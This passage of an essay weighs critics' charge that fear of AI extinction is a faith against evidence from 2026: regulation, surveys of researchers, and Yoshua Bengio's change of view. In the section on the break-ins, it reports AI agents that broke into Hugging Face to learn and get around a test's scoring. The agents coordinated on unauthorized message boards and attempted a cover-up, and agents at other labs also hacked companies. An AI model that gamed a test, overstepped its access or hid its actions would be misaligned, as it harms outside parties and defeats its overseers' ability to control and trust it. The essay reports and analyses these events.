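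American law has also tended to respond late to harms. The Los Angeles Times article *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) recalls that doctors identified black lung, the coal miners' disease, in the mid-nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. It argues that the AI industry accepts regulation only if it has designed the rules. That may well be right, but mining companies delayed rules for a century without any talk of extinction, so the lack of a law on algorithmic bias in 2026 is weak evidence that such talk has distracted regulators. One of the few federal laws on AI from these years, the Take It Down Act of 2025, addresses a present-day harm by making it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

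### Rules that serve both aims

Some rules would help both people who fear extinction and people who want to stop biased decisions. An auditor who can examine a company's training data and internal tests could look for signs that a model deceives its makers or treats Black and white job applicants differently. A rule that makes companies report incidents could cover both an agent that escapes a test environment and a false face match that sends the wrong person to jail. In practice, whether a rule serves both groups depends on its definitions. California's threshold leaves out the wrongful arrest, and Amodei's list of tests leaves out discrimination against job applicants.

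Widening the definitions would require an agency to hire more staff or give each subject less time, because an engineer who can find hidden goals in a model does not necessarily know employment law. But much of the work serves both purposes. Officials have to win access to the company's systems, protect whistleblowers and decide what records a company must keep, and they only need to do this once.

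Liability also serves both aims, so critics and safety advocates have more reason to agree on it than their quarrel suggests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Khan called for officials to enforce existing laws against AI executives, just as Gebru would want when software leads to a false accusation. Liability does less to prevent a very large disaster, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion did $1 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Safety advocates therefore have a reason to want tests before release that has nothing to do with helping the industry.

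Efforts to reduce different present-day harms can also conflict. To check whether software discriminates by ethnicity, a company usually needs data on people's ethnicity, which privacy law protects. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European omnibus extends the legal basis for using such data to detect bias. The consumer organization BEUC and Europe's data protection authorities worried about how far the Commission's proposal went, and the authorities asked for strict limits. So critics who care about both bias and surveillance would have faced a difficult choice about this rule even without the safety movement.

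Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a single American agency that would test the safety of AI systems, protect personal data and promote competition. They say that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but would be "wholly incomplete". Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future similarly thinks lawmakers should heed the executives' warnings but not let them write the rules. Safety testing and data protection would compete for money and staff within a single agency. But the agency would have to publish a budget, so anyone who suspected that work on extinction was crowding out work on surveillance could check how many people worked on each.

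## Does the evidence of 2026 fit the description of a faith?

Gebru and Torres usually support the charge of faith by pointing to resemblances and ancestry, but neither resemblance nor ancestry shows how people who fear extinction treat evidence. By that standard, a belief looks like a faith if nothing could count against it, if people adopt it from someone they admire without weighing the reasons, and if hardly anyone outside a small circle holds it. Such a belief could still be true, but the charge of faith is about how people came to fear extinction and why they still do, and 2026 supplied much more evidence about that than 2023 did.

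### What would have to happen first

Shortly before 2026 began, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, called talk of existential risk "speculative ideology". He was responding to two 2025 works, the scenario "AI 2027" and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his account, both depend on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. El Louadi searched the record from 2023 to 2025 and found none of the things this argument requires, namely machines that keep improving themselves, machines that understand their own strategic situation, and lethal misalignment that engineers can't fix.

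His best evidence is that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then leveled off, and that people, not models, came up with every major new design. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He infers diminishing returns from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, on which yearly gains shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100 percent. He also cites sixty years without an intelligence explosion, although for most of that time no program could write usable code.

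El Louadi concedes that his data don't rule out a later acceleration. He wants scholars to assign a low probability to near-term catastrophe until someone produces "concrete, replicable evidence". That is a reasonable demand, but it undercuts his label. If an experiment could raise or lower the probability, he is describing a hypothesis with little support so far, and he uses the word "hypothesis" himself elsewhere in the paper.

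In their 2023 Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues had already tried to describe such evidence. They called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but not impossible, and named "checkpoints" that would make it more credible. One was a fully automated economy, in which machines mine the metals, make the chips, and build the power plants and data centers. Until then, they argued, a superintelligence would need people and would presumably want to keep them alive. It might manipulate people into doing the physical work, and to counter that they proposed public education and software that detects manipulation. Another checkpoint was a government giving AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction.

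Richards and colleagues mention "pseudo-religious fervor" only in passing. Their main comparison is with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the conclusion follows without anyone having to estimate the probability. The comparison fits the longtermist calculation well, but it doesn't fit people who fear extinction because of what AI systems are doing.

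### The break-ins

After OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to get around it.

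The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, a September essay, adds that the agents used message boards they had set up without permission to plan the break-in and an attempted cover-up. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own agents had hacked other companies, four by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's. Security researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had attacked more than two dozen other sites, but OpenAI had not confirmed most of those attacks when the essay appeared.

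Agents that coordinate in secret and try to hide what they did come closer to El Louadi's "strategic awareness" than anything he had to consider in 2025. The self-improvement he looked for is still missing. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026) notes that some systems can now propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes, but that such results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The agents also haven't passed the checkpoints of Richards and colleagues because, although they broke into computer systems, they depended throughout on electricity and chips that people supplied.

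Safety advocates read the break-ins as early signs of losing control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and she doubted that the world would get another warning as clear. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The agents were reportedly trying to do well on a test, not to harm Hugging Face. This supports the advocates' reading, because the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that machines with ordinary goals will seize whatever helps to achieve them. But Cotra's percentage is an impression, since there is no established way to measure how close an incident is to a takeover.

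On the other reading, careless companies tested faulty products. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the researchers running the test did not know the agents had got out. The Nation's essayist, who takes the danger seriously, thinks the episodes show that the engineers "aren't even remotely competent" to handle it. Gebru had argued in an earlier interview with The Markup that describing models as if they were human lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". By that argument, saying that a swarm "escaped" overlooks the company that failed to contain it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete dangers, such as the use of AI models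 in operating nuclear systems, need rigorous evaluation.

These readings are compatible, because a company that doesn't notice what its agents are doing has lost control of them, at least for a while. They differ in what they imply about the future. El Louadi wants people to update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, and the rule makes the difference easier to see:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false).

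Suppose someone puts the chance that humanity will permanently lose control of AI at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. If careless companies would have produced these break-ins whether or not AI is controllable in the long run, the chance stays at 5 percent. If the break-ins are twice as likely in a world heading for loss of control, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same incident can reasonably alarm Cotra and leave a critic unmoved. They also show why the incidents don't make extinction likely, since even the higher estimate is below 10 percent and a permanent loss of control would not necessarily kill everyone.

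Many critics dismissed the alarm as marketing. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls it "doom trolling", meaning that companies spread scares about their models to convince investors that the models are powerful. The Nation answers that outside investigators uncovered many of the hacks, and that the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026, a poor result for a marketing campaign. When someone asked Gebru to debunk a widely praised account of the Hugging Face break-in, she replied on X that she hadn't spent decades in research "to talk about the Cookie Monster not being real". Critics don't have to refute every excited post, and the essayist agrees that this one made the agents sound too human. But the break-in happened, and a critic who won't discuss it can be accused of having a mind that no evidence could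 change either.

### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio is Gebru's main example of the fear passing from one person to another. In the Truthdig conversation, she spoke of a "secular religion" because of his sudden change after talking to Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes a slower change, which began when he read a draft of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument about losing control of superhuman machines, but thought such machines were decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned better, although he thought its builders had probably changed little except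 the scale. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

His other statements from 2023 fit this account. In *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the research institute he founded in Montreal, he said that he signed because of an "unexpected acceleration" and probably wouldn't have done so a year earlier. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

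Bengio doesn't mention Tegmark in the essay, which proves little, since people often misjudge what persuaded them. He admits that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking. Tegmark may well have pushed him toward a conclusion he was already approaching. But Gebru's version leaves out ChatGPT and GPT-4, which arrived between his old view and his new one. The motive she suggests, a wish to feel important, is also hard to square with his discomfort. He writes that he had to face the possibility that his life's work was destructive, and that on some days he wished he could brush the thought away. (Warning the world does make a person important, whether he enjoys it or not.)

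If the belief spread through admiration for leading figures, it should have reached the people around Bengio first. By Gebru's account, Bengio's brother holds the opposite view, and Kyunghyun Cho, a well-known researcher who once worked under Bengio, has publicly blamed ideologies such as effective altruism for the doomer narrative. The Noema essay has four authors, three of whom work at Mila, the institute Bengio founded.

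Bengio has also put his belief in a form that evidence could change. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* splits the danger into four probabilities and combines them into one estimate, so good evidence against an essential step would lower the total. He doesn't claim to know the values and proposes polling experts for them.

### What researchers outside the labs think

The most dramatic estimates do come from insiders. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in autumn 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not a representative sample, because it found them through its own contacts and included too many people from safety teams. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google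 DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known survey of the wider field four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round in full. AI Impacts conducted it in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences, received 2,052 replies (10 percent), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The table compares their answers with those from the previous round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and from three other surveys.

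| Survey | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% for extinction or similar loss of power |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,489 across three wordings) | Median 10%, mean 18.3% on the general wording |
| Delphi study | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030 |
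| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity |
| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Over 40% put an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more |

The rows measure different things. The Delphi study, which questioned a panel of experts over several rounds, counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The AI Impacts question combines extinction with a permanent loss of power, so an answer of 10 percent does not mean a 10 percent chance that everyone dies.

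The low response rate is a more serious problem, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer. If everyone who didn't answer would have said zero, the mean across all the invited researchers would be about 1.4 percent (18.2 × 1,489 ÷ 19,874). That is surely too low, but the answers alone don't show by how much. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, warns that small changes in wording can greatly change the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes some people's low opinion of its method to "misunderstandings."

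Still, these researchers answered more than a year before the break-ins and Coxon's resignation, so neither event can explain their worry. They also disagree with one another. When AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Their fears are also closer to the critics' than the critics might expect. Among them, 83 percent saw substantial or extreme reason for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, against 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another study that Portfolio also cites, only 3 percent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern, though someone can think the risk is real and still worry more about something else.

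The Cybernews survey has the most recent answers and the smallest sample. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent of respondents found it very plausible, and 33.3 percent somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the largest group, 37.9 percent, saw malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, takes the survey to suggest that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". That is probably true, but an online survey of 103 people, taken a month after Coxon's posts, is weak evidence for it.

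*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A safety advocate will say that people worry once they understand the arguments, but a critic can reply that people learn the arguments after they start to worry, as converts learn scripture. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow people who study the arguments without already being inclined to believe them.

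Researchers have changed their forecasts as AI has changed. AI Impacts asks them when there will be a 50 percent chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, then jumped to 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and reached 2042 in the latest round. Prophets whose date approaches without any sign of the end usually pick a later one, whereas researchers have moved theirs earlier. But because all three revisions were to earlier dates, they can't show whether researchers would choose a later date if progress stalled. The forecasts are also uncertain because they depend on how the question is framed. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098.

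According to Insider.gr, the doomers seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026. But by mid-September, 17 percent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026). The fear is no longer confined to insiders, but the poll was taken a week after Coxon's posts and mostly reflects what people had just heard. Few of those 17 percent can have read the report on the Hugging Face attack, and they may have come to the belief in much the way Gebru says Bengio did.

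### Whose list of harms has changed?

In September 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper and the AI researcher Alex Turner used the critics' argument about evidence against them. They replied that the list of harms the critics call "real", as opposed to imaginary, had shifted to include agent swarms and autonomous weapons.

The charge that the critics overlooked some dangers holds for swarms of AI agents. The harms that Gebru listed in 2023 did not include them, and hundreds of agents attacking a company would have sounded like the science fiction she objected to. In September 2026, The Nation reported that even people who doubted the talk of an AI takeover were warning that criminals might use a similar swarm to attack government websites or water treatment plants. The charge is weaker for weapons, because the 2023 Nature editorial warned of an arms race in AI-powered weapons and the Noema essay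 of the same year listed military misuse among the pressing risks.

Critics can answer that they add a harm to their concerns once there is evidence for it, as careful people should. That rule works for harms a society can survive and learn from, like the false face matches, but it works poorly for extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it. Everyone has to make decisions about that risk on early and ambiguous evidence.

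Their other answer is that the shift is no concession about machines out of control. In its October article on AI that does harm by obeying, The Nation says that "the killer robots are already here" and quotes the writer Richard Seymour, who argues that the purposes embodied in any technology are human. This is convincing about the Israeli army's targeting systems, whose operators wanted the deaths. The agents at Hugging Face are a harder case, because OpenAI wanted a test and nobody there ordered an attack. A critic can still hold OpenAI responsible, as a dog's owner is responsible when it bites, but that is different from claiming that the agents were obeying.

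The events of 2026 haven't changed Gebru's priorities. In a CNN interview reported by Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she said that presenting AI mainly as a national security issue does not help society. She argued that this can take decisions about AI out of public debate, and that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between countries draws attention away from discrimination and concentrated power.
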